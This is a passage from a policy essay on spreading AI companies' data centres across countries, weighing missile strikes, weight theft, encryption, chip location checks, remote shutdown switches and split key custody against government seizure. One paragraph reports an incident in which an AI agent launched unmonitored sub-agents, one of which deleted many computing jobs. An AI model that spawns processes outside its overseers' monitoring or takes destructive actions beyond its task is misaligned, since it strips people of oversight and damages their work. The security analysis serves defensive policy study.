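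AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that a fire or power cut in one should not stop the others. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Further strikes hit the Bahrain region in March, and the last reported strike was in early April. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that the damage spread beyond the direct hits, as shock waves and fires harmed delicate equipment and cooling systems broke down. AWS stopped billing customers in the UAE region and urged them to move their work elsewhere.

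On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised news about restoring services "in the coming months". By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

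An AI company with copies of its weights elsewhere would keep its models after such an attack, but it would have to replace any destroyed chips. The global chip shortage could make that take longer than repairing the building.

In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named the new AI campus, Stargate UAE, as a possible target and included a map of the site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

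The threat has so far mostly changed the Gulf projects rather than stopped them. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plan. They said the first phase would continue with extra protection, while the remaining capacity would probably be split among several sites around the country. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

The financial damage depends on how long the danger lasts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a short war that caused a six-month delay, raised construction costs (excluding computing equipment) by 10%, and required war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year. In that case, the UAE site was worth 1.7% less than the American one. With a one-year delay, 20% higher costs and a 1% premium, it was worth 7.8% less and fell to sixth place.

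Even the second scenario may be too mild. The paper cites an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that is a yearly price and insurers kept charging close to it, a site's premium would be several times that in the model's worst case. If a lasting peace made cover cheaper, the UAE would regain much of its advantage.

### Concrete, interceptors and spare capacity

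Emirati officials are considering blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive military data, halls inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah in the north. Thick concrete or rock can protect chips from drones with small warheads. It cannot enclose the whole site, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a gigawatt of heat must be released outside. Cooling equipment, power lines and transformers usually remain above ground, and an attacker can stop the chips by destroying this equipment. The planned backup power and cooling would help most if builders put them well away from the main systems.

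The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Jamming can make a drone lose its satellite navigation or its link to an operator, but it works less well on weapons that can steer without either. Interceptors have to work almost every time to stop a whole attack. If each one has a 90% chance of stopping its drone, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 20 drones in an attack is only about 12%. At 99%, the chance rises to 82%. Defences are therefore most useful when the buildings can survive a few hits.

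Spare capacity can keep a service running after a site is lost, but it doesn't protect the site itself. AWS's zones offered little protection from this attack because they were all within reach of the same enemy. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* makes the same point about the limits of zones within one region. A backup site should be in a country that the same war would not reach. Keeping chips idle there would be very expensive, so an AI company would more likely use them for less urgent work, such as research experiments, and switch them to serving customers in an emergency.

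### When dispersal makes an attack less costly

A company's average yearly loss to attacks is each site's share of capacity multiplied by its yearly chance of destruction, added up across all sites. Suppose the chance is 0.1% at home. If the illustrative company keeps half of its capacity there and puts an eighth in each of four equally safe countries, its average loss stays at 0.1% a year, but the worst single strike destroys half of its capacity instead of all of it. If one of the four host countries instead has a 4% yearly risk, the average loss rises to about 0.6%, because the company is now much more likely to lose an eighth of its capacity.

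Spreading sites can also change the chance of an attack. An enemy gains less from hitting one of ten modest data centres than from hitting a 5-gigawatt campus, and must find and reach each one to destroy them all. But each location needs its own air defences, and ten weakly defended sites may be easier to damage than one strongly defended campus. The UAE's new plan makes sense if interceptors are plentiful or if most of the sites are well enough protected to survive without them. All the sites would still share the risk of attack, since Iranian missiles can reach the entire country.

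A data centre's neighbours and customers also affect its risk of attack. Iran justified the strikes by citing Amazon's support for the American military. An enemy has several reasons to strike a data centre that is next to an American air base, serves military customers and carries an American company's name. Finland and Canada are also American allies, but an attack on a site there could bring all of NATO into the war.

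Relying on a strong ally for defence can also weaken protection against expropriation. The UAE depends on American-made Patriot and THAAD missile defences and on the American forces at Al Dhafra. If the US government seized a developer and the UAE kept the developer's site running for its former owners, the US could threaten to withhold new interceptors. The threat would be most persuasive during a war, when the site would especially need them.

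## How foreign sites make theft of models easier

Copies of a model in several countries protect a company against missiles, but each copy is also something to steal.

### What a spy could want

A model's weights are the most obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, and can do so without the owner's monitoring or limits on dangerous uses.

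A company's training methods are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. The paper recommends compartmentalisation, so that each employee learns only what the job requires. This would limit what a spy could get from any one foreign site, but it would also make the site less independent, because its staff could not run it without headquarters after a seizure at home.

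A site that runs the model also handles customers' requests. If ministries and companies use the model for confidential work, an intelligence service might value those requests more than the weights. It might also want to influence the model covertly. If it could alter the weights or the software at one site, it might make the model write flawed code for chosen customers. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs really come from a particular set of weights, which could help detect such tampering.

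One form of theft, distillation, doesn't require access to a data centre. A competitor collects many of a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary of Anthropic's report, says the company expects its defences against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

### Why nobody may notice

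Theft of a model is harder to notice than theft of a chip, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder could take a model's weights and misuse them without anyone knowing.

According to RAND, most intrusions by well-resourced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of reported thefts by states is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

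An incident at Anthropic shows that detection can depend on visible damage. According to the summary of its August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started others that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is the only reason staff learned about the agents. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Someone quietly copying a model would not have caused such a disruption.

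Because model weights are so large, a company can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves a site. Suppose a site sends out 10,000 answers a second, each of 4 kilobytes. It needs an outgoing link of about 320 megabits a second, which would take at least 14 hours to transmit a 2-terabyte model. A site that takes part in training needs a much faster link. At the 170 to 420 gigabits a second estimated earlier for low-communication training of a trillion-weight model, a full copy would take between 38 and 94 seconds. Strict limits therefore suit inference better than training across several sites. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would prevent many thefts with few drawbacks, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

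### A common scale for security

Developers and governments now discuss the protection of model weights using a scale from RAND's study. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop. For each level, the study sets a benchmark of measures such as guarding, access rules and tests by friendly hackers. The benchmarks for the higher levels require several independent layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the model.

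| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and indiscriminate attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

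The top two levels differ mainly in how badly a state wants the model. A leading state can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but it gives top priority to only a handful. Experts agreed much less about these levels than about the lower ones. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

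RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. A non-profit task force is now trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The acknowledged contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI.

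The draft would make it hard to divide work between countries because it keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that each occupy a single facility and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Any data over that limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. The draft suggests, as a speculative example, that sites could train a model together by exchanging updates this way once a day. If each training step took ten seconds, the sites would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, about 17 times as many as in the first test of DiLoCo. The draft leaves open whether an encrypted long-distance link could ever be safe enough to replace physical delivery.

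### What developers say they meet

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it aimed to protect its stronger models against most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies. This aim did not cover states that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Its measures included limiting outgoing data, requiring a second employee to approve access to weights, and allowing staff computers to run only programs on an approved list.

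According to the published summary, the August report repeated these exclusions for state attackers and sophisticated insiders, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop the most capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, likewise puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recommends a higher level, SL4, for the industry and says that protection should cover insiders up to and including the chief executive.

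Developers are trying to improve their security. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had tested prototypes and planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon, although the prototypes lacked matching physical security. It also added the physical security of data centres to its goals for July 2027, because it was building more sites of its own. OpenAI tells governments that want to host its models that its protections include hardware security features and increase with the models' capabilities.

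The agencies most likely to want to steal a frontier model from a foreign site are the intelligence services of the host country and of rival states. Anthropic says it cannot yet reliably stop state attackers.

### What a foreign site adds

Every data centre needs technicians, guards and builders, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting, with interviews and close monitoring for the most sensitive jobs, but are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without a government's help. Vetting is harder abroad because the company has to check careers and contacts in another country, and the government best placed to help may itself want the model.

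Even contractors who work far from the weights can create security risks. In April 2026, contractors at firms that labelled data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection system to access several models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. They could use the models but did not obtain the weights, and Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

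Renting a site also adds the landlord's employees to the people who might steal a model. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputes whether Anthropic's exclusions could cover staff at companies such as Amazon and Google. It argues that such an employee would need neither a state's backing nor a newly discovered software flaw to steal a model, so a company that promises protection against ordinary insiders has to protect against them too. This dispute matters more when sites are spread across countries, because each new landlord has its own hiring practices and each country has its own labour law.

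Local suppliers add more people and equipment to check. A company may use the same chips everywhere, but it will often need different builders, power companies and network operators in each country. RAND's benchmark for SL3 covers the whole supply chain, including the air conditioning. Links between the sites are another risk, since the data may cross several countries and pass through equipment the company doesn't own.

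A host country's agencies have powers that a foreign spy lacks. They might be able to enter a data centre openly, or order a local employee to cooperate and keep quiet about it. Brookings notes that even close allies have their own rules on access to data, which may not match American interests. RAND assumed in most of its analysis that a foreign state would have to work in secret, but it warned that model weights would be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. It also lists a military takeover as one way to obtain weights. A host that expropriates a data centre may therefore get the model along with the chips, unless encryption keeps the weights unreadable.

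Finally, the home government can do less to prevent theft abroad. The researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in late 2024 that China would find it "a lot easier" to steal models trained abroad, partly because American agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND also expected weights to be significantly harder to secure abroad. Neither quantified the difference. The difference is probably smaller for attacks over a network, which can reach a site in any country, than for those that need an employee's help or physical access.

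### The chance that one copy leaks

The risk of theft grows with each site that holds the weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that the illustrative company has a 2% yearly risk of theft at home and a 4% risk at each of its four foreign sites, and that all five sites hold the newest weights. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98 × 0.96⁴, or 16.8%, compared with 2% if the company had stayed at home.

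Nobody knows whether the risks are independent, but the total must lie between 4% and 18%. It is 4%, the risk at the riskiest site, if thefts coincide as much as possible, and 18%, the sum of the sites' risks, if no two sites ever suffer a theft in the same year. The table gives the same three figures for other arrangements.

| Where the newest weights are | Thefts coincide | Independent | Thefts never coincide |
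|---|---|---|---|
| Home only (2%) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Home and two foreign sites at 4% | 4% | 9.7% | 10% |
| Home and four foreign sites at 4% | 4% | 16.8% | 18% |
| Home and four foreign sites at 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 10% |
| Home and four foreign sites at 1% | 2% | 5.9% | 6% |
| Home and one foreign site at 1% | 2% | 3.0% | 3% |

Extra sites help protect a company against seizure but increase the risk of theft, because the company survives a home seizure if at least one useful site remains, but keeps its model secret only if no site leaks. A weakness shared between sites makes seizure more dangerous. In the earlier example, it cut the chance of keeping any foreign site from 59% to 20%. But if each site's own risk stays the same, a shared weakness lowers the chance of a leak, because a thief who has copied the model once gains little by copying it again elsewhere.

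Putting the newest weights at only two of the four foreign sites would reduce the company's yearly risk of theft from 16.8% to 9.7%. But if each site has a 20% chance of surviving a home seizure, the chance that the company keeps a foreign site with its best model would fall from 59% to 36%.

Even then, theft may cost more than dispersal saves. If the yearly chance of a home seizure is 2%, dispersal saves a tenth of the company's capacity in one year out of fifty, or 0.2% of capacity a year on average. Keeping weights at all four foreign sites also adds 14.8 percentage points to the yearly risk of theft. Dispersal would therefore be worthwhile only if a theft cost the company less than about 1.4% of the value of all its capacity. A strong deterrent effect or sites without valuable weights could change this result.

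The calculation treats each theft as a single event. An intruder who went undetected for years could take every new model, which would do far more damage than the loss of one that competitors will overtake within months. But the company itself might suffer little of the harm. If a foreign agency secretly used a stolen model to attack computer networks, the company might not lose any customers. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore accept more risk of theft than its home government or the public would want.

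### Chips and models in the Gulf

The strongest disagreement about these risks concerns the Gulf. In late 2024, experts who spoke to Transformer worried that China would steal models from data centres there, or that a host country would pass on American chips. Chips are easier to count than copies of a model's weights, and some are harder to move than others. According to Brookings, the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal than a standard Nvidia processor.

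But a Chinese company can use chips without having them in China. Pilz pointed out that a Gulf operator could let Chinese customers use them remotely, or train a model for them and send it over. Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, of which about 100,000 would go to G42 and the rest to American companies working there. Smugglers who diverted 1% of the total would obtain 5,000 chips. If G42 rented out its whole share, the customer could use 20 times as many, and an inspector who counted the racks would find nothing missing. Supervisors would have to check who the customers were and what they ran on the chips.

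The protection varies greatly between projects. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares the main agreements as they stood in October 2025.

| Project | Who runs the AI systems | Security terms known by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | Microsoft, inside G42's buildings | A binding agreement between the companies, and conditions on chip exports |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and other American companies, in a campus that G42 owns | Broad commitments between the two governments, with details still under negotiation |
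| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Amazon runs the cloud service | No published agreement beyond export controls and the companies' own rules |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | No published agreement beyond export controls |

The Microsoft agreement is the most detailed. G42 must check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese ones, and a joint committee should review compliance every quarter. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", which would separate the most advanced chips and the model weights from the rest of the site. But the agreement apparently doesn't cover systems that G42 runs without Microsoft. Later that year, Washington approved exports to G42 and Humain. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require activity logs, audits and American inspections.

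Hussain (2026), in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, supports the UAE deal and wants the United States to loosen its chip restrictions. Hussain proposes fitting location trackers to the chips and making future shipments depend on how often, and when, the UAE lets chips be diverted. The paper adds that the UAE already has the Gulf's only export-control system for goods with both civilian and military uses, which would save the United States some of the cost of enforcement. That saving depends on the UAE enforcing the rules even when it would rather not.

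Most of these terms protect against China and do much less to protect against the host. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, so an agreement that relies on G42 to keep outsiders away does not protect the models from the Emirati state. Inspections also weaken the protection against expropriation that dispersal is meant to provide, because American officials who can visit a site and read its logs will know what to shut down if the US government ever decides to seize the company.

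Supporters reply that it could be worse if American companies stayed away, because the Gulf states might buy Chinese equipment and sites there would have no American supervision. Chavez warned that China's progress in chips was shortening the time available to form partnerships. The agreements have already had some effect, since G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its shares in several Chinese technology companies. Chavez also cautioned that, without effective oversight, the projects could be American in name but work against American interests.

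The reply is a convincing case for selling chips and cloud services under supervision, but a weaker one for sending the newest model weights to the Gulf. If a developer keeps its best model out of the region, nobody can steal it there, whoever supplies the region's chips.

### Could a foreign site be safer than a domestic one?

Being in a foreign country does not in itself make a data centre less secure. According to the summary of its August report, Anthropic warned that its exposure was growing as it added computing capacity from providers with uneven security. Many of those providers' sites are in the United States. Stealing a model from a hurriedly rented data hall in Texas could be easier than stealing one from a purpose-built site in Finland.

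A company can also design security into a new site from the start. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on physical features, hardware and staffing that take years to prepare. A foreign campus planned around these requirements might be better protected than the company's older American sites. A close ally with a capable security service could also make up for some of the help the company loses by building abroad. Brookings accepts that foreign hosting can be reasonable and asks which work each country could safely host.

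Even a very safe site adds risk if it holds an extra copy of the model's weights. If the yearly chance of theft is 2% at the home site, adding four foreign sites at 1% each would raise the total to 5.9%. Total risk falls only if the safer site replaces a riskier one, for example if the company removes the weights from a badly protected site at home when the foreign one opens.

Of the foreign arrangements, a single well-guarded copy adds the least risk of theft. If that copy carried a 1% yearly risk, the total would rise only to about 3%, and the company would have one place abroad where its best model could keep running. But the site would have to survive the seizure, and in the earlier example it had only a 20% chance of doing so. Keeping the risk as low as 1% against hostile states would probably also require American help with vetting and counter-intelligence, which the US government could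 refuse, or withdraw once it wanted the site closed.

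## What encryption and remote locks can do

A company can make a copy of its model less useful to a thief, or to a government that seizes the data centre, by encrypting the weights and keeping the key elsewhere. Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without the key, a secret number that is typically 256 bits long and too long to guess. A large model may take up 2 terabytes, but its key takes up only 32 bytes, so the company can send or withhold the key almost instantly.

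Encryption can protect a model's weights more easily in storage than in use. Chips cannot calculate with encrypted numbers at anywhere near a useful speed, so a site has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. It is hard to do this without letting the people at the site read them.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Chip designers have tried to solve this problem with confidential computing, which sets aside a protected part of a machine that the machine's own administrators cannot look into. Nvidia has offered it on its AI chips since the H100. A foreign site could use it as follows:

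1. The company encrypts the weights on its own systems and sends the file to the site. The key stays on a key server, which can be in another country.
2. When a machine at the site starts, it calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing a single character of that software would change the fingerprint.
3. The key server sends the machine a random number. The chip signs this number and the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built in. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old answer.
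4. The server uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. This exchange is called remote attestation.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open.
6. The machine decrypts the weights into protected memory and runs the model there.

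If the server withholds the key, a machine that is already running still has it and can keep working until it restarts. The lock takes effect sooner if the approved software has to renew the key regularly. With a renewal every 24 hours, a seized site would stop within a day. But a broken cable or a failed server could then also stop a site that nobody had seized. The company would need backup key servers, and each one would be another target for thieves.

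### What the locks leave exposed

Withholding the key makes the model unreadable, but the chips still work. A host government that seized the site could erase the machines and run another model on them, such as one with public weights. It would still have most of what the company paid for, because chips are the main cost.

Protected memory is also weaker against someone who has physical possession of the machine. Its designers mainly wanted to keep out other software and curious administrators, and researchers have published several attacks that defeat it on commercial hardware when the attacker has physical access. A state that seized a running site would have specialists and laboratories, and the machines would still contain the key.

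A government that seized a data centre might be able to use the model without reading its weights, as long as it kept the site running and the key server detected nothing wrong. Attestation checks which software is running, but not who is using it or whether soldiers are in the control room.

The system also depends on the chip's designer, whose certificates the key server uses to check that a machine is genuine. Most designers of advanced AI chips are American. If the US government could make one of them certify an altered machine, a key server in Helsinki might send the key to that machine, and the government could then read the data on it.

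Encryption can still reduce the risk of theft considerably. In the earlier example, each of four foreign sites had a 4% yearly risk. If half of that came from thieves who copied stored files or intercepted them in transit, encryption would cut the risk to 2% per site, and the company's total risk would fall from 16.8% to 9.6%.

### Checking where a chip is

The American debate about locks on chips is mostly about smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed the smuggling was real, but that his company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces these controls, has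 so few resources that stopping the smugglers has been almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The leading proposal is to check a chip's location by timing its replies. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light does in fibre, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. It could delay its reply to seem farther away, but it could not seem closer.

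CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, judged this method, backed up by physical inspections, to be the most robust and feasible. The cost would be manageable but not trivial. CSET also warned that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One possible weakness, described by Tee and Happel in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its signing key. They propose identifying each chip by the quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

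Location checks would probably need no new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only have to update the chips' firmware (their built-in software), and that even an imperfect check could give investigators an early warning. Some companies already have similar tools. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country the chips are in.

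None of this would stop a host government from seizing a data centre, because the chips would still be at the location given in their export licence and would pass every check.

### What American bills would require

The main bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. The two chambers were still negotiating in mid-November, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

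The version in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require that every advanced AI chip sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The department could accept several kinds:

- Auditors could visit the site periodically and count the chips.
- An American company or its subsidiary could periodically attest that every chip was accounted for, if it kept secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal.
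- The chips could answer timed messages from landmark servers.

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would let a dishonest operator prepare for them. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected the cost to private companies to stay below the statutory threshold for mandates.

The second option would discourage companies from making their foreign sites independent. If a company gave local owners control of the chips so that the site could survive a seizure at home, it could no longer attest that it controlled them. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, which would help the US government find all of a company's foreign capacity if it decided to act.

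Huizenga's bill says that nothing in it directs the department to require kill switches or geofencing (a lock that stops a chip outside an approved area). *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety campaign page supporting the bill, says that it "explicitly forbids" them, but the text does not go that far. The bill leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact and tells officials to study ways of preventing unauthorised use. A future administration that wanted a remote lock would have to find authority elsewhere, but this bill would not prevent it from doing so.

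Although Nvidia's public slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," it has apparently been more flexible about chip tracking in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could of course track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".

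### Switching chips off from a distance

Remote disabling is much less advanced than location checking. In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* described locking or slowing down misused chips as a future possibility, once chips had the mechanisms to do it. Foster wants to go further than the current bill. Before the bill was introduced in 2025, he told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Newsroom America, he now plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect.

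Unlike encryption, an operating licence would soon leave a host that seized a data centre with chips that did not work. That might deter a seizure better than any treaty. But if an American agency or chip designer issued the licences, the US government could switch off every foreign site the same way, including those the company had built to survive a seizure at home. To protect itself against both governments, the company would need the lock to be controlled by someone neither could command.

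### A switch with several key holders

Bostrom's remote switch is meant to do this for data centres inside the United States. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key and periodically send signed messages to the American sites, which would run only while messages from at least N of those countries kept arriving. A government that had seized a site could not defeat the switch by cutting the internet connection, because the machines would stop without the messages. Each message would also need a date or a fresh random number, so that nobody could record it and send it again later.

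Bostrom suggests, as an example, that no country should be able to stop the sites alone, but that any two-thirds of the countries could together. Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose five countries hold keys, and a hostile power that wants to stop the company has an independent 20% chance of coercing each one. If any one country can stop the sites, the hostile power's chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it needs three countries, its chance is only 5.8%.

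A high threshold also makes the switch harder to use when there is a good reason. Suppose that after a real seizure each country has a 70% chance of being willing to stop the sites. A country might refuse because it fears retaliation or hopes for a favour. The table compares the two risks, assuming that the countries decide independently.

| Countries needed to stop the sites | Chance that a hostile power can force a stop | Chance that a justified stop succeeds |
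|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 99.8% |
| Two | 26% | 97% |
| Three | 5.8% | 84% |
| Four | 0.7% | 53% |
| Five | 0.03% | 17% |

With five countries, Bostrom's two-thirds rule would require four to agree to a stop. A hostile power could almost never force a stop under this rule, but a justified stop would fail nearly half the time.

The US government could also press the holders to keep sending messages. If a stop requires four of the five countries to withhold their messages, two messages are enough to keep the sites running. A government with a 20% chance of coercing each holder would then have a 26% chance of getting at least two messages, even if all five holders wanted to stop the sites. If a stop requires only three countries, the government needs three messages and its chance falls to 5.8%, so requiring three is the best compromise here.

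It is again generous to assume that each country gives in independently of the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single threat, such as American sanctions, works on all five countries, and that otherwise each has about an 11% chance of giving in. Each country's total risk is still 20%, but the chance of coercing at least three rises from 5.8% to 11%. No threshold could bring that chance below 10%, because the single threat would work on all five.

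The switch can also be defeated by changing the part of the machine that checks the messages. If ordinary software does the checking, the new managers can delete it. Firmware is harder to replace, because chips normally accept only versions that their designer has signed. But the US government could order an American designer to sign a version without the check. It could also forbid installing the switch. Bostrom's scheme therefore needs a government that accepts the limit in advance and cannot easily remove it later.

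A foreign-controlled lock, if it worked, would protect the weights, which dispersal cannot do. In an earlier example, the weights were worth 80 to the government and all the chips 20, so a seizure still gained it 90 when half the chips were abroad. If using the domestic copies of the weights also required foreign approval, and this lock held half the time, the expected gain would fall to 50. But the company's researchers use the weights every day, and one unlocked copy on a research cluster would defeat the lock.

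### Who should hold the keys

The company faces a similar choice about where to keep the keys to its foreign sites. If it keeps them at headquarters, a thief who copies an encrypted file in Abu Dhabi cannot read it, and a host government that seizes the site loses access to the model when the key expires. But a home government that takes over the headquarters can run or stop every foreign site. Staff there are subject to American law and could hardly refuse to hand over the keys.

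Storing the keys in the host country lets the site restart without headquarters, but it also lets the host's police get both the keys and the encrypted weights at once. A trustee in a third country would be safer from the host, but would be a single person or institution that others could bribe, threaten or hack.

The company could instead divide each key. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the value at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the curve. For example, if the curve is y = 7 + 2x + x², the key is 7, and five holders might receive the points (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Any three of these are enough to work out the curve and the key, but many curves of this kind pass through any two. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two points give no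 information about the key. The holders should release their shares only to the protected memory of an approved machine, because anyone who combined three of them elsewhere could keep the key for good.

| Who holds the keys | Home government seizes the company | Host government seizes the site | A thief copies the stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | It can run or stop every site | It keeps the chips but loses the model when the key expires | The thief must also break into headquarters |
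| A trustee in the host country | It cannot stop the site by withholding the key | It can probably get the chips and a readable model | The thief may find the file and the key in the same country |
| Five holders in different countries, any three of whom can act | It must win over three holders, and so must the old owners | It keeps the chips but has at most one share of the key | The thief needs three shares or a way into a running machine |

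Divided custody adds less protection than its lead in the table suggests. In an earlier example, a foreign site had to meet five conditions to survive a home seizure. Each had a 70% chance of being met, so the site had about a 17% chance of surviving. One condition was that a friendly party held the key. If three of five holders had to approve instead, and each had a 70% chance of doing so, that condition would be met 84% of the time, but the site's overall chance would rise only to 20%. If the same five holders controlled the keys to all four foreign sites, one refusal by the group would stop all four.

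The company may also need permission to send keys abroad. American export rules generally require the same authorisation for handing over a decryption key as for the controlled software or technology it unlocks, if the sender knows the key will be used to unlock it. A government that wanted to keep control over foreign sites could therefore let a company export the encrypted weights but refuse permission to send the key.

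A company could keep the key to its newest model at headquarters, or divide control of it among a group of key holders, and give a local trustee the key to a year-old model. A host government that seized the site would probably get only the older model. If the home government seized the company, the site could keep serving customers with the older model while its owners tried to persuade three key holders to release the better one.

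## Whether an AI company should be hard to expropriate

If a company divided its keys among several countries and trained foreign staff to run its sites independently of headquarters, no single government could easily take it over. This would benefit its shareholders, and Bostrom argues that it would also benefit the rest of the world. Critics of the AI industry, however, want the public to take over these companies.

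### What secure ownership is meant to achieve

Bostrom argues that if foreigners trust that nobody will confiscate their shares, foreign citizens, funds and governments can invest in the company and profit from its success. Influential people in the home country who own shares also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Bostrom compares this to how multinationals building in countries with unreliable courts bring in prominent local business families as co-investors.

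Foreigners could plausibly share in the profits this way, but they would have much less say in what the company does. At Anthropic, for example, a trust and the co-founders' company will keep control through their special shares, whatever shares anyone else buys. The US government can also block foreign investors from gaining control of a company or restrict their voting rights, as Bostrom acknowledges.

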